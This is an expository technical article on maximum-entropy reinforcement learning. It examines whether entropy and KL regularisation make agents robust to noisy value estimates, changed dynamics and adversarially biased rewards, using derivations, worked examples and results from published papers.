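# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and robustness to noise and biased rewards: what the theory establishes

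## Soft reinforcement learning and the meanings of "robust"

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot or plays a game, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, also called soft or entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, adds a bonus for acting unpredictably. Many researchers say this bonus makes agents robust, meaning roughly that the agents keep working when conditions differ from those in training. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which conditions differ and how.

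### The entropy objective

At each step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a from a set A. It receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). These transition probabilities are called the dynamics. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find a policy with the highest expected return. If the agent can observe the whole state, some policy that never randomises attains that maximum.

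Entropy measures how random a policy is in a given state:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

It is zero when the policy always picks the same action and reaches its maximum, log|A|, when all |A| actions are equally likely. The maximum-entropy objective adds it to the reward at every step:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

The temperature α sets the weight of the bonus, and setting α = 0 recovers the ordinary problem. The bonus applies to future steps as well as the current one, so the agent gains by moving to states where it will have several good options. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, contrast this with older exploration rules that randomise only the current choice.

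The effect of the temperature α depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing α by ten, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) report that a badly chosen temperature can drastically degrade performance, and they tune α automatically during training so that the policy's average entropy matches a target.

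### The soft update and the soft policy

To solve the problem, define the soft action value Q(s,a) as the reward for taking a in s plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Ordinary value iteration sets V(s) to the largest Q(s,a). The soft version replaces the maximum with a log-sum-exp:

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

The matching soft policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α).

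For a single decision between two actions with rewards 2 and 1, at α = 1, the weights are e² = 7.389 and e¹ = 2.718, which add up to 10.107. The soft policy therefore picks the better action with probability 0.731 and the worse one with probability 0.269. The soft value is log 10.107 = 2.313, the sum of an expected reward of 1.731 and an entropy of 0.582.

Why is this the best policy for the bonus objective? Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, give a short proof for one decision. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are equal. Write out the KL divergence from any policy π to the soft policy, multiply by α and rearrange. In the entropy-bonus case the result is

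Σₐ π(a)Q(a) + α H(π) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(a)/α) − α KL(π ‖ soft policy)

The left side is the total π earns, including the entropy bonus. On the right, only the KL term depends on π, and it can only lower the total, so the maximum is the log-sum-exp, which only the soft policy attains. In the example, always taking the better action earns 2 and choosing by a fair coin earns 1.5 + 0.693 = 2.193, both below the maximum of 2.313. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same update from the Gibbs variational principle, the general form of this identity.

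Extending the one-step result to many steps takes one more argument. Adding a constant c to every Q adds c to the log-sum-exp, and raising any single Q never lowers it. So if two guesses at V differ by at most d in every state, they differ by at most γd after one soft update. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) states this contraction property for the entropy case. Soft value iteration, which repeats this update, therefore converges to the same V from any starting point. If it starts from the value of an arbitrary policy, the first update cannot lower that value in any state, by the one-step identity, and neither can any later update. The limit is therefore at least as high as the value of every policy, and the soft policy attains it.

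The recursion is older than deep reinforcement learning. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) gave it for tasks of fixed length in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, and noted that replacing its soft maximum with an ordinary maximum gives the classical algorithm.

### What the bonus costs

An agent that sometimes takes the worse action on purpose gives up some reward, and there is a simple limit on how much. Let J(π) be the ordinary expected return of a policy and B(π) its discounted sum of entropies. Entropy lies between 0 and log|A| at each step, so B(π) lies between 0 and log|A|/(1−γ). Let π_best have the highest ordinary return and let π_soft be the soft policy. Then

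J(π_best) ≤ J(π_best) + α B(π_best) ≤ J(π_soft) + α B(π_soft) ≤ J(π_soft) + α log|A|/(1−γ)

The middle step holds because π_soft maximizes the sum. The soft policy therefore loses at most α log|A|/(1−γ) in ordinary return. The bound appears in this form in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) and in the tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

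Suppose the two-action choice above repeats forever with γ = 0.9. The best ordinary return is 2/(1−0.9) = 20. The soft policy at α = 1 has a return of 17.31, a loss of 2.69, which is within the bound of 6.93.

The bound is often much looser than that. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the true loss shrinks exponentially in 1/α, at a rate that depends on the problem, and they give a lower bound that matches up to a polynomial factor. The single two-action decision shows the same pattern:

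| Temperature α | Probability of the better action | Soft value | Reward lost | Bound (α log 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 2.005 | 0.018 | 0.173 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 2.063 | 0.119 | 0.347 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.313 | 0.269 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 4.991 | 0.450 | 3.466 |

Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.25 halves the bound but cuts the loss by a factor of more than six. At low temperatures the bonus causes almost no loss, but the policy is also nearly deterministic, so most of any protection that comes from acting randomly is gone.

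All of this assumes a finite set of actions. With continuous actions, such as motor torques, an integral replaces the sum, entropy can be negative, and log|A| has no direct counterpart.

### Penalties towards a reference policy

A close relative of the entropy bonus is a penalty for straying from a chosen reference policy π₀. The agent then maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) − α KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π₀(·|sₜ)) ) ]

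and the optimal policy becomes proportional to π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α). The reference acts as a prior weight on each action. If π₀ gives the better action in the example a probability of only 0.1, then at α = 1 the optimal policy takes that action with probability 0.232 instead of 0.731.

When π₀ is uniform, KL(π ‖ π₀) = log|A| − H(π), so the penalised objective equals the entropy-bonus objective minus α log|A| per step. Over an infinite discounted task, this subtracts α log|A|/(1−γ) from every policy's score, which does not change which policy is best. The loss bound also generalises. Müller and Cayci show that the loss is at most α times the discounted KL divergence from an optimal policy to the reference. This bound is infinite if π₀ rules out an action that every optimal policy needs.

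The equivalence fails when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. Suppose each step gives a reward of −0.5, α = 1, and the agent has two interchangeable actions. Choosing between them at random earns an entropy bonus of 0.693, so each extra step is worth +0.193 and the agent does best to prolong the episode. Under the KL penalty, the same step is worth −0.5. Schulman and colleagues compared two versions of soft Q-learning (a method that learns the soft action values from experience) on Atari games. The versions differed only in the constant added to each step's reward. The entropy-bonus version did slightly better than the standard algorithm and the KL version did worse, so they suggest that the benefit may come from this constant, which rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, rather than from entropy itself.

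### Four kinds of disturbance

Claims that these methods are robust rarely specify what the agent is robust to. The word has at least four meanings, which can be illustrated with a warehouse robot that carries parcels.

- **Noisy estimates during learning.** The robot learns its action values from a limited number of trips, and each trip gives a slightly different reward and outcome. The environment is exactly what it seems to be; the estimates are wrong, and more data would correct them.
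- **Noise in actions or observations at deployment.** Training has finished, but now the wheels slip at random or the camera image jitters. The errors vary from step to step and average to zero.
- **Changed dynamics.** The warehouse lays a new floor, or someone leaves a pallet in the usual corridor. The transition probabilities now differ from those of the nominal environment, the one in which the robot trained, and they differ in the same way every day.
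- **Reward bias.** The designers wanted parcels delivered intact, but the training reward counted parcels moved. No amount of further training on that reward closes the gap.

A method can handle one kind of disturbance and do nothing for the others. For example, averaging over more samples reduces noise but leaves bias unchanged. We can therefore infer little about a method's robustness to one kind of disturbance from evidence about another, unless some argument connects them.

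### Average case and worst case

The meaning of "robust" also depends on how success is measured. *Maximum entropy RL (provably) solves some robust RL problems* (Eysenbach, 2021), a plain-language article, distinguishes two approaches. One trains on a range of environments and maximises average performance over them. The other, which the field calls robust reinforcement learning, looks for a policy that does well in every environment in some set.

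Average-case and worst-case robustness can rank policies differently. For example, policy X might score 10 in an easy environment and 2 in a hard one, while policy Y scores 5 in both. If the environments are equally common, X has the higher average, 6 to 5, but Y has the better worst case, 5 to 2. If the easy environment occurs only one time in ten, X's average falls to 2.8, below Y's 5. The worst-case ranking stays the same because it doesn't depend on how common each environment is.

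The worst-case standard has a formal version, the max-min objective:

max over π of min over (r̃, p̃) in the robust set of E[ Σₜ γᵗ r̃(sₜ,aₜ) ]

Here r̃ and p̃ are altered rewards and dynamics. The robust set contains the alterations that the guarantee covers, and an imagined adversary picks the worst one. A budget ε usually limits how far the adversary can go. The objective is ordinary reinforcement learning if the set contains only the training environment, and no policy can guarantee anything if it contains every possible reward. Tirinzoni, Chen and colleagues point out that, between these extremes, the most convenient sets let the adversary choose separately in each state and often lead to policies that are too conservative.

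Under this objective, a random policy can do better than every deterministic one, which is impossible in the ordinary problem. In the earlier example with rewards 2 and 1, suppose the adversary sees the policy and then subtracts 2 from the reward of one action. An agent that always takes the first action ends with 0, and one that always takes the second ends with −1. Choosing by a fair coin guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. The soft policy at α = 1 guarantees 0.269, which is better than either fixed choice but worse than the coin. Its entropy therefore provides some robustness here, but the soft policy must be optimal against a different set of disturbances.

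### Where the expectation came from

The idea that entropy brings robustness began in statistics, with a theorem about forecasting. A forecaster assigns probabilities q to the possible outcomes and, when outcome x occurs, incurs a penalty of −log q(x), known as log loss. The true distribution is known only to belong to some set. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, showed that under broad conditions the distribution with the most entropy in the set is also the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss. They credit the basic result to Topsøe (1979) and extend it to other kinds of loss. With two outcomes and nothing else known, a 50:50 forecast has a loss of 0.693 whichever outcome occurs, whereas a forecast of 0.731 and 0.269 has a loss of 1.313 if the second occurs. Grünwald and Dawid did not recommend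 choosing the maximum-entropy distribution on the basis of this result, and cautioned that worst-case reasoning has problems of its own.

Ziebart and colleagues extended the theorem to sequences of decisions, where an observer predicts someone else's actions. Among all predictors that match certain observed averages, the one with maximum causal entropy (entropy that conditions each action only on what has happened so far) has the smallest worst-case log loss. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), applied the approach to problems such as predicting taxi drivers' route choices. The theorem assumes the dynamics are known, and its guarantee concerns prediction accuracy. It does not establish how much reward a policy will collect if the dynamics or the reward turn out to be wrong.

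Later papers barely discussed that difference. Haarnoja and colleagues (2017), who introduced soft Q-learning for continuous actions, cited Ziebart when listing robustness to uncertain dynamics among the benefits of random policies. They argued that an agent with several ways to do a task has more options for recovering from a perturbation. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced an algorithm that trains a random policy and a value estimate together, and it became one of the best-known methods in the family. The paper states that maximum-entropy policies "are robust in the face of model and estimation errors", again citing Ziebart and giving no proof of its own.

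The intuition is reasonable but limited. Eysenbach describes a policy that adds noise to its own behaviour and so practises recovering from disturbances. This prepares the agent only for disturbances that resemble its own random actions, and the intuition doesn't identify which ones do. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) wrote that earlier work had conjectured that these methods are robust but, to their knowledge, had never formally proved it. They set out to supply the proofs, beginning with changes to the reward. Later work still makes the claim in general terms. For example, Mahajan and Seymour (2026) open *Soft Q(λ)* by listing robustness among the things that entropy regularisation improves.

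Three views of the robustness claim have since developed. The first is that the benefit arises during learning, because a soft update is less sensitive than a hard maximum to errors in noisy value estimates. The second is that the entropy term implicitly sets up a game against an adversary. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) hints at how this could work by showing that a regularised problem is an ordinary one with a modified expected reward, where the modification depends on the policy. The third is that entropy is the wrong tool for handling changed dynamics, and that an agent facing them needs a method whose update accounts for the worst case over transitions.

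## The case that soft updates tame noise during learning

An agent that is still learning has only imperfect estimates of its action values. Ordinary value iteration uses the largest estimate in each state, so it tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. One argument for soft updates is that they weaken this tendency. Another is that regularisation makes the errors of successive updates cancel. The two arguments rely on different penalties.

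### Why the maximum comes out too high

Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Neither estimate is biased, but the larger of the two has an expected value of 1/√π ≈ 0.56, although the true maximum is 0. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected maximum of several noisy quantities is never less than the maximum of their expectations. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

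The error also compounds, because the inflated value of one state enters the estimates for every state that leads to it. If every state has two such tied actions and each update makes fresh errors of the same size, then at γ = 0.9 the estimated values settle around 0.56/(1−0.9) = 5.6, even though the true values are 0.

Replacing the maximum with the log-mean-exp, α log( (1/|A|) Σₐ exp(Q(a)/α) ), gives an expected value of about 0.21 in the two-action example at α = 1. The log-mean-exp is the soft value minus the constant α log|A|. The log-sum-exp of soft value iteration adds back α log 2 = 0.69 and comes to 0.90, which is higher than the hard maximum. An agent with two equally good actions earns that 0.69 as an entropy bonus by choosing at random, so noise accounts only for the other 0.21. For the same action values, the log-sum-exp is never below the maximum, so the reduction in bias shows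 up only when a soft agent's estimates are compared with the correct soft value, rather than with an ordinary agent's estimates.

The bias is smaller because the log-sum-exp bends gradually where the maximum has a sharp corner. For independent errors with standard deviation σ that is small compared with α, a second-order expansion gives

bias ≈ σ² (1 − Σₐ π(a|s)²) / (2α)

where π is the soft policy. In the example this comes to 0.25, close to the exact 0.21 even though σ is as large as α. The bias shrinks with the square of the noise, so halving σ cuts it to about a quarter. With a hard maximum over tied actions, halving σ only halves the bias.

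Softening has a cost when the actions really do differ. The log-mean-exp then mixes in the worse action and gives too low an answer for the value of the best one:

| Temperature α | Overestimate when both actions are worth 0 and the estimates are noisy | Underestimate when the actions are worth 2 and 1 and the estimates are exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard maximum) | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
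| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

No single temperature is best in both columns. A high temperature helps early in learning, when the noise is large, but only does harm later, when the estimates are good.

### G-learning and a falling temperature

Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, built an algorithm, G-learning, around this trade-off. It is a version of Q-learning, the standard method that improves its action values after every observed step. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′, G-learning moves its estimate for that action part of the way towards

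r + γα log Σₐ′ π₀(a′|s′) exp(Q(s′,a′)/α)

With a uniform reference policy π₀, the second term is γ times the log-mean-exp. The temperature starts very high, so the target at first averages over the next actions. The temperature then falls as data accumulate, until the update becomes ordinary Q-learning.

Fox and colleagues argue that there is always a temperature α at which the target is unbiased. Averaging over the next actions gives a target that is too low, and maximising gives one that is too high. The target changes continuously with α, so it must be correct on average somewhere in between. If two actions are worth 2 and 1 and their estimates have standard normal errors, the expected maximum is 2.20, the plain average is 1.50, and a temperature of about 0.35 gives the correct value of 2. With four times as much data, the standard deviation of the errors halves and the correct temperature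 falls to about 0.04. The argument proves that the right temperature exists but gives no way to find it, and the temperature would differ from state to state. In practice, Fox and colleagues let 1/α grow in proportion to the number of updates and chose the rate from five preliminary runs.

They tested G-learning on an 8 × 8 grid where the agent's moves sometimes ended in a random slide to a neighbouring square. Each step had a fixed cost in one version and a random cost in the other two, with a standard deviation of 2 or 4 around an average between 1 and 3. Over 100 runs of 250,000 updates each, G-learning beat every competitor in both noisy versions, with less bias, smaller errors in its values and a better greedy policy (the policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate). The competitors included Q-learning and Double Q-learning, which reduces the winner's curse by keeping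 two sets of estimates. G-learning's advantage was smaller when the cost was fixed. The preliminary runs also fit the theory, since the best temperature schedule fell more slowly when the costs were noisier.

The same experiments included a control algorithm that always averaged the values of the next actions instead of taking the highest. In every version, it beat Q-learning at first and then fell behind. Q-learning did worse early on because its updates used estimates that were too high by chance, which later updates had to correct.

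Some early mistakes matter little, though. Noise rarely reverses the order of two actions when one is far better, and choosing the wrong one loses little reward when they are nearly equal. With two actions and standard normal errors, the expected loss from picking the action with the higher estimate is 0.05 for a true gap of 0.1, 0.24 for a gap of 1, and 0.01 for a gap of 4. Fox and colleagues point out that the loss is greatest when the gap and the noise are of similar size, although biased values that spread from one state to another can make even a clearly bad action look good.

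G-learning learns faster than Q-learning, but its temperature goes to zero, so it ends at the same deterministic policy that Q-learning would reach with enough data. The result therefore supports soft updates as a remedy for noisy estimates during learning, but gives no reason to expect the trained agent to cope better with randomness in its environment, such as a slippery floor.

### Softmax averages in deep reinforcement learning

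Another way to soften the maximum is to average the action values under the soft policy, Σₐ π(a|s)Q(s,a), without adding the entropy. In the tied two-action example at α = 1, this average has an expected value of about 0.36, between the log-mean-exp and the maximum. But raising one action's value also shifts probability between the actions, so the average can change by more than the values did. The contraction argument for soft value iteration therefore fails, and repeated updates may not converge. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this average can cause problems in practice and proposed the log-mean-exp, which they call mellowmax, as a replacement that keeps the convergence guarantee.

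Song, Parr and Carin (2019), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, found that the flawed version works surprisingly well. They assumed that all m actions in a state have the same true value and that only the estimates differ. Under that assumption, they proved that the softmax average never overestimates by more than the maximum does, and that its overestimation grows steadily as the temperature falls. They also bounded the size of the improvement. It is at least

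δ / (m exp(δ/α))

where δ is the largest gap between action values, and at most

(m−1) max{ 1/(1/α + 2), 2Q_max/(1 + exp(1/α)) }

where Q_max is the largest possible value. Neither bound is tight enough to predict much. With two actions, α = 1 and δ = 5, the guaranteed improvement is only 0.02. With Q_max = 100 the upper limit is about 54. The assumption of equal values also removes the case in which softening hurts, so the theorem cannot show that the trade is worth making.

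The experiments carry more weight. Song and colleagues took DQN, a well-known deep version of Q-learning, and changed only the operator that computes its learning targets. The agent explored exactly as before, so any difference came from the update and not from more random behaviour. Average scores over five runs were higher on all six Atari games they tried:

| Game | Maximum | Softmax average | Log-mean-exp |
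|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 8,332 | 11,307 | 11,776 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,369 | 2,857 | 2,459 |
| Crazy Climber | 90,923 | 106,422 | 99,601 |
| Breakout | 255 | 346 | 356 |
| Asterix | 197 | 8,868 | 11,204 |
| Seaquest | 4,090 | 8,067 | 6,476 |

Asterix is a standard example of runaway overestimation. With the hard maximum, the overestimation eventually made the gradients explode, but with the softmax average they did not. The estimated values were lower under softmax, as the theory predicts. But Song and colleagues tuned the temperature over three settings and reported the best, and a poor setting could lower the score drastically. When they combined softmax with a double version of DQN, a temperature of 1 gave a Seaquest score of 272, compared with 5,695 for the hard maximum. Unlike Fox and colleagues on their small grids, they saw no gain from lowering the temperature during training instead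 of keeping it constant.

Soft updates reduce the bias that comes from maximising over noisy estimates, which partly justifies the soft actor-critic paper's statement that maximum-entropy policies are robust to estimation errors. The noise itself still passes through a soft update much as it passes through a hard one.

### Averaging errors across updates

Removing the noise takes some form of averaging, and a different penalty provides it. Suppose that at each update the agent pays a KL penalty for moving away from its own previous policy, instead of from a fixed reference. Let q_k be its action values after k updates and τ the weight of the penalty. The new policy maximises Σₐ π(a)q_k(a) − τ KL(π ‖ π_k), and the identity from the one-step problem gives

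π_{k+1} ∝ π_k exp(q_k/τ)

The previous policy π_k was itself proportional to π_{k−1} exp(q_{k−1}/τ), and so on back to the start. If the agent began with a uniform policy, then

π_{k+1} ∝ exp( (q_0 + q_1 + … + q_k)/τ )

The policy therefore depends on the sum of all past value estimates, in which errors of opposite sign cancel. The algorithm doesn't need to store the old estimates, because the previous policy already encodes their sum.

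Vieillard and colleagues made this precise in *Leverage the Average* (2020). Write ε_j for the error in update j and ‖·‖ for the largest absolute entry over all states and actions. In the form given by Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021), in *Geometric Value Iteration*, the bound on the shortfall of the policy after k updates is

(2/(1−γ)) × [ ‖ (1/k) Σⱼ εⱼ ‖ + (2q_max + τγ log|A|)/k ]

where q_max is the largest size the action values reach. The important feature is that the errors are inside the norm, so the bound averages them first and measures the result afterwards. The usual bounds for value iteration measure each error first and then add up the sizes. If the errors alternate between +1 and −1, their average size is 1 but their average is 0. With independent errors of standard deviation σ, the average has a standard deviation of σ/√k, which goes to zero as learning continues.

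The cancellation requires each error to average to zero given everything that happened before it. Errors from drawing fresh random samples at every update meet this condition. Errors from a neural network may not, because a network that cannot represent the value of some state will make much the same error there each time.

### Separating the KL penalty from the entropy bonus

Many algorithms use both a KL penalty with weight τ and an entropy bonus with weight α. Define w = τ/(τ+α), the KL penalty's share of the total. The same derivation then gives

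π_{k+1} ∝ exp( q̄_k/α ), where q̄_k = (1−w) Σⱼ w^(k−j) q_j

This is the ordinary soft policy at temperature α, except that it uses a moving average of past values instead of the latest ones. The average weights the errors in those values the same way, so its own error is (1−w) Σⱼ w^(k−j) ε_j. If the errors ε_j are independent, each with standard deviation σ, the error in the average has a long-run standard deviation of σ√((1−w)/(1+w)).

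| Share w | KL weight τ as a multiple of α | Standard deviation left from independent errors | Part left of an error that repeats at every update | Updates until the starting values count for less than 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (entropy alone) | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 58% | 100% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 23% | 100% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 7% | 100% | 459 |

With entropy alone, w is zero and the policy depends only on the latest estimate, including its errors. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference does no better, because the policy still depends only on the latest values. The averaging comes from the penalty towards the previous policy. Kitamura and colleagues also conclude from Vieillard's analysis that Shannon entropy gives no advantage in how errors propagate, so they leave it out of their own method.

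Averaging also reduces the maximisation bias, even for an agent that never acts at random. In the example with two tied actions, setting w = 0.9 cuts the standard deviation of the estimates from 1 to 0.23 and the expected maximum from 0.56 to 0.13, which is below the 0.21 from the log-mean-exp at α = 1.

Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, analysed an algorithm of this kind. They let both weights shrink to zero while holding the ratio w fixed. In this limit the entropy bonus disappears and the policy is no longer random, but the agent still keeps a moving average of its past values and takes the action with the highest average. This result seems to me hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent resists estimation noise because it acts unpredictably.

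The algorithm also uses samples efficiently. Kozuno and colleagues assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. They prove that the agent then needs about H³/ε² samples per state-action pair to come within ε of the best return, where H = 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. No algorithm can do better, up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary Q-learning needs about H times as many samples just to estimate the action values to within ε.

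Davey, Shilova and colleagues (2025), in *StaQ*, give a bound that shows the role of each penalty. The distance between the optimal soft values and the moving average q̄_k is at most

γ^(k+1) ‖Q*‖ + C Σᵢ γⁱ w^(k−i) + Σᵢ γⁱ ‖E_(k−i)‖

Here Q* is the optimal soft action value, C is a constant that depends on the rewards and the entropy bonus, and E_j is the moving average of the errors up to update j. The first two terms vanish as learning continues, more slowly when w is larger than γ, leaving the last term as a floor. As the KL weight goes to zero, E_j becomes just the latest error ε_j, so errors from different updates no longer cancel.

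Davey and colleagues report that two earlier analyses, one by Cen and colleagues and one by Zhan and colleagues, found instead that errors have the least effect with no KL penalty. The likely explanation is that a bound based on the maximum size of each error does not account for cancellation between errors, so it reflects only the slowdown that the penalty causes. Such a bound is appropriate if the errors really are as bad as possible at every update, but it is too pessimistic for sampling noise.

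Exact averaging is difficult with neural networks because the sum of many networks is not a network of the same size. Most practical methods approximate the new policy, which adds another error. Davey and colleagues instead keep the last M value networks in memory and average those. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, performance improved as M grew and then levelled off near that of the full average.

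### What entropy contributes

With a KL penalty alone, the influence of the starting values fades only as 1/k, so reducing it to one part in 10,000 takes about 10,000 updates. Adding enough entropy to bring w down to 0.9 makes the influence fade as 0.9^k, so 88 updates are enough. But the agent also forgets old estimates, so the noise settles at 23% of its original level instead of falling towards zero.

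Kozuno and colleagues show that this speed has a statistical benefit, because an agent that needs fewer updates can use more samples for each. Their guarantee for the final policy holds for any target accuracy ε up to 1/H, but only up to 1/H² without entropy. At γ = 0.9, those limits are 0.1 and 0.01. The researchers don't know whether the limits come from the algorithm or only from their proof.

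Forgetting can also help when the earliest errors are the worst. An older algorithm, Ψ-learning, in effect penalises departures from the previous policy and has no entropy bonus. It is "gap-increasing", meaning that it keeps lowering the values of apparently worse actions relative to the best one. Fox and colleagues observed that if early noise makes a good action look bad, Ψ-learning has to undo the accumulated penalty. G-learning outperformed it on their noisy grids, although G-learning had a tuned temperature schedule and Ψ-learning had no temperature to tune. Even with that caveat, the result illustrates that a guarantee about the long-run average implies little about the first few thousand steps.

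A fixed penalty can also reduce the number of samples needed if the soft objective is itself the goal. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) analyzes a simple learner that estimates the dynamics from samples and then solves the soft problem as if the estimates were exact. Once the errors in the action values fall below the temperature α, the loss in the soft objective shrinks with the square of those errors. Reaching accuracy ε then takes about H³/(εα) samples per state-action pair instead of H³/ε², apart from logarithmic factors and a minimum number of samples. At α = 1 and ε = 0.01, the first figure is a hundredth of the second.

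An entropy bonus makes the soft problem easier to learn, but the saving disappears if the agent's real goal is the ordinary return. Suppose there are two actions, γ = 0.9, and the agent must come within 0.01 of the best ordinary policy. Under the general bound on how much the bonus can reduce the return, α must then be about 0.0014. This is well below ε, and Liu shows that in this range the requirement goes back to H³/ε².

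### Errors that repeat

None of these methods averages away an error that is the same at every update. If ε_j = b for every j, the moving average tends to b for any value of w, as shown by the column of 100% entries in the table above. Kitamura and colleagues give the general formula for weights that add up to 1. The mean of the averaged error is the weighted average of the individual means, while its variance depends on the squares of the weights. Spreading the weight over many updates therefore reduces the variance but does not change a mean that all the errors share.

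They also show that a constant penalty can fail to handle random errors in practice. In their example, updates are exact except at every hundredth step, which has an error between 0 and 100. On small mazes, agents with a weak KL penalty kept oscillating, and agents with a strong one found the best policy but took much longer. They therefore raise the penalty when the current error is large and let it decay afterwards, so that bad updates get less weight. The agent cannot observe its true error, so the deep version of the method instead uses the largest recent gap between its predictions and its learning targets. In their experiments, this kept learning stable without a target network, the slowly changing copy of the network that deep Q-learning normally needs.

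Such a scheme can only recognise errors that stand out. A faulty sensor that adds 0.5 to the reward for one action does so at every update, so all the updates look equally reliable. The mismatch between predictions and targets can fall to zero, because the agent learns to predict the faulty reward accurately. The extra 0.5 can change which policy is best, and more data will only make the agent more certain of the wrong values.

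## The case that entropy protects against an adversarial reward

Averaging cannot remove a constant error in the reward, but the second argument for entropy deals with wrong rewards directly. It treats the penalty on the policy as the most an adversary could lower the agent's return by altering the reward, so maximising the penalised objective also maximises the worst-case return. The proof is short, but specifying which rewards the adversary may choose is difficult, and the best-known version of the theorem is wrong by a constant.

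### The penalty as a loss to an adversary

In the single-decision case, the agent has a policy π, a reward r and a reference policy π₀ that gives every action nonzero probability. The adversary lowers the reward of each action a by Δr(a), so the agent receives r̃(a) = r(a) − Δr(a). A negative Δr(a) raises the reward. The agent's expected loss is Σₐ π(a)Δr(a), which the adversary could make arbitrarily large if Δr were unlimited.

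Convex duality supplies the limit. The graph of a well-behaved convex function is the upper edge of a family of straight lines, each with its own slope and offset. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, apply this to the KL penalty, with the reward changes as the slopes:

α KL(π ‖ π₀) = max over Δr of [ Σₐ π(a)Δr(a) − α( Σₐ π₀(a) exp(Δr(a)/α) − 1 ) ]

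The first term in the bracket is what the adversary takes, and the second is a price it pays for changing the reward. To check the formula, differentiate the bracket with respect to Δr(a) and set the result to zero. This gives π(a) = π₀(a) exp(Δr(a)/α), or

Δr(a) = α log( π(a)/π₀(a) )

The bracket is concave in Δr, so this is its maximum. Substituting it back turns the first term into α KL(π ‖ π₀). The second term is zero because Σₐ π₀(a) exp(Δr(a)/α) becomes Σₐ π(a) = 1.

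The price can therefore become a limit. Let the adversary choose any change whose price is zero or less:

Σₐ π₀(a) exp(Δr(a)/α) ≤ 1

The bracket never exceeds α KL(π ‖ π₀), and for these changes the loss is no larger than the bracket. So the adversary can take at most α KL(π ‖ π₀), and the worst case above takes exactly that much. For every policy,

Σₐ π(a)r(a) − α KL(π ‖ π₀) = min over permitted Δr of Σₐ π(a)( r(a) − Δr(a) )

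The policy that maximises the left side also maximises the right side, which is the max-min objective for this robust set. If a policy never takes some action, the adversary can only approach the minimum, by raising that action's reward without bound.

### A worked case with two actions

With two actions whose rewards are 2 and 1, α = 1 and a uniform reference, the soft policy takes the better action with probability 0.731. The adversary's best choice is to subtract log(0.731/0.5) = 0.380 from the better action's reward and add 0.620 to the other's. This change is exactly at the adversary's limit, since 0.5 × e^0.380 + 0.5 × e^−0.620 = 0.731 + 0.269 = 1. Both actions then have a reward of 1.620, which is also the value of the KL-penalised objective.

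The adversary must raise the second reward to lower the first, because the limit does not let the first fall at all if the second stays at 1. Doing both reduces the agent's expected reward as long as the agent rarely takes the second action. At the worst case, lowering the first reward by another 0.1 would require raising the second by another 0.337, and the agent's expected reward would rise from 1.620 to 1.638.

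Other policies do worse against the same set:

| Policy | Expected reward if nothing changes | Most the adversary can take | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 2 | 0.693 | 1.307 |
| Soft policy | 1.731 | 0.111 | 1.620 |
| Fair coin | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Always the second action | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

In the earlier example, the fair coin did better than the soft policy against an adversary that subtracted 2 from one reward and left the other unchanged. That change is far outside the present set, because 0.5 × (e² + 1) is 4.19. The soft policy is the best response to one particular adversary, and the choice of α and π₀ determines which reward changes that adversary can make.

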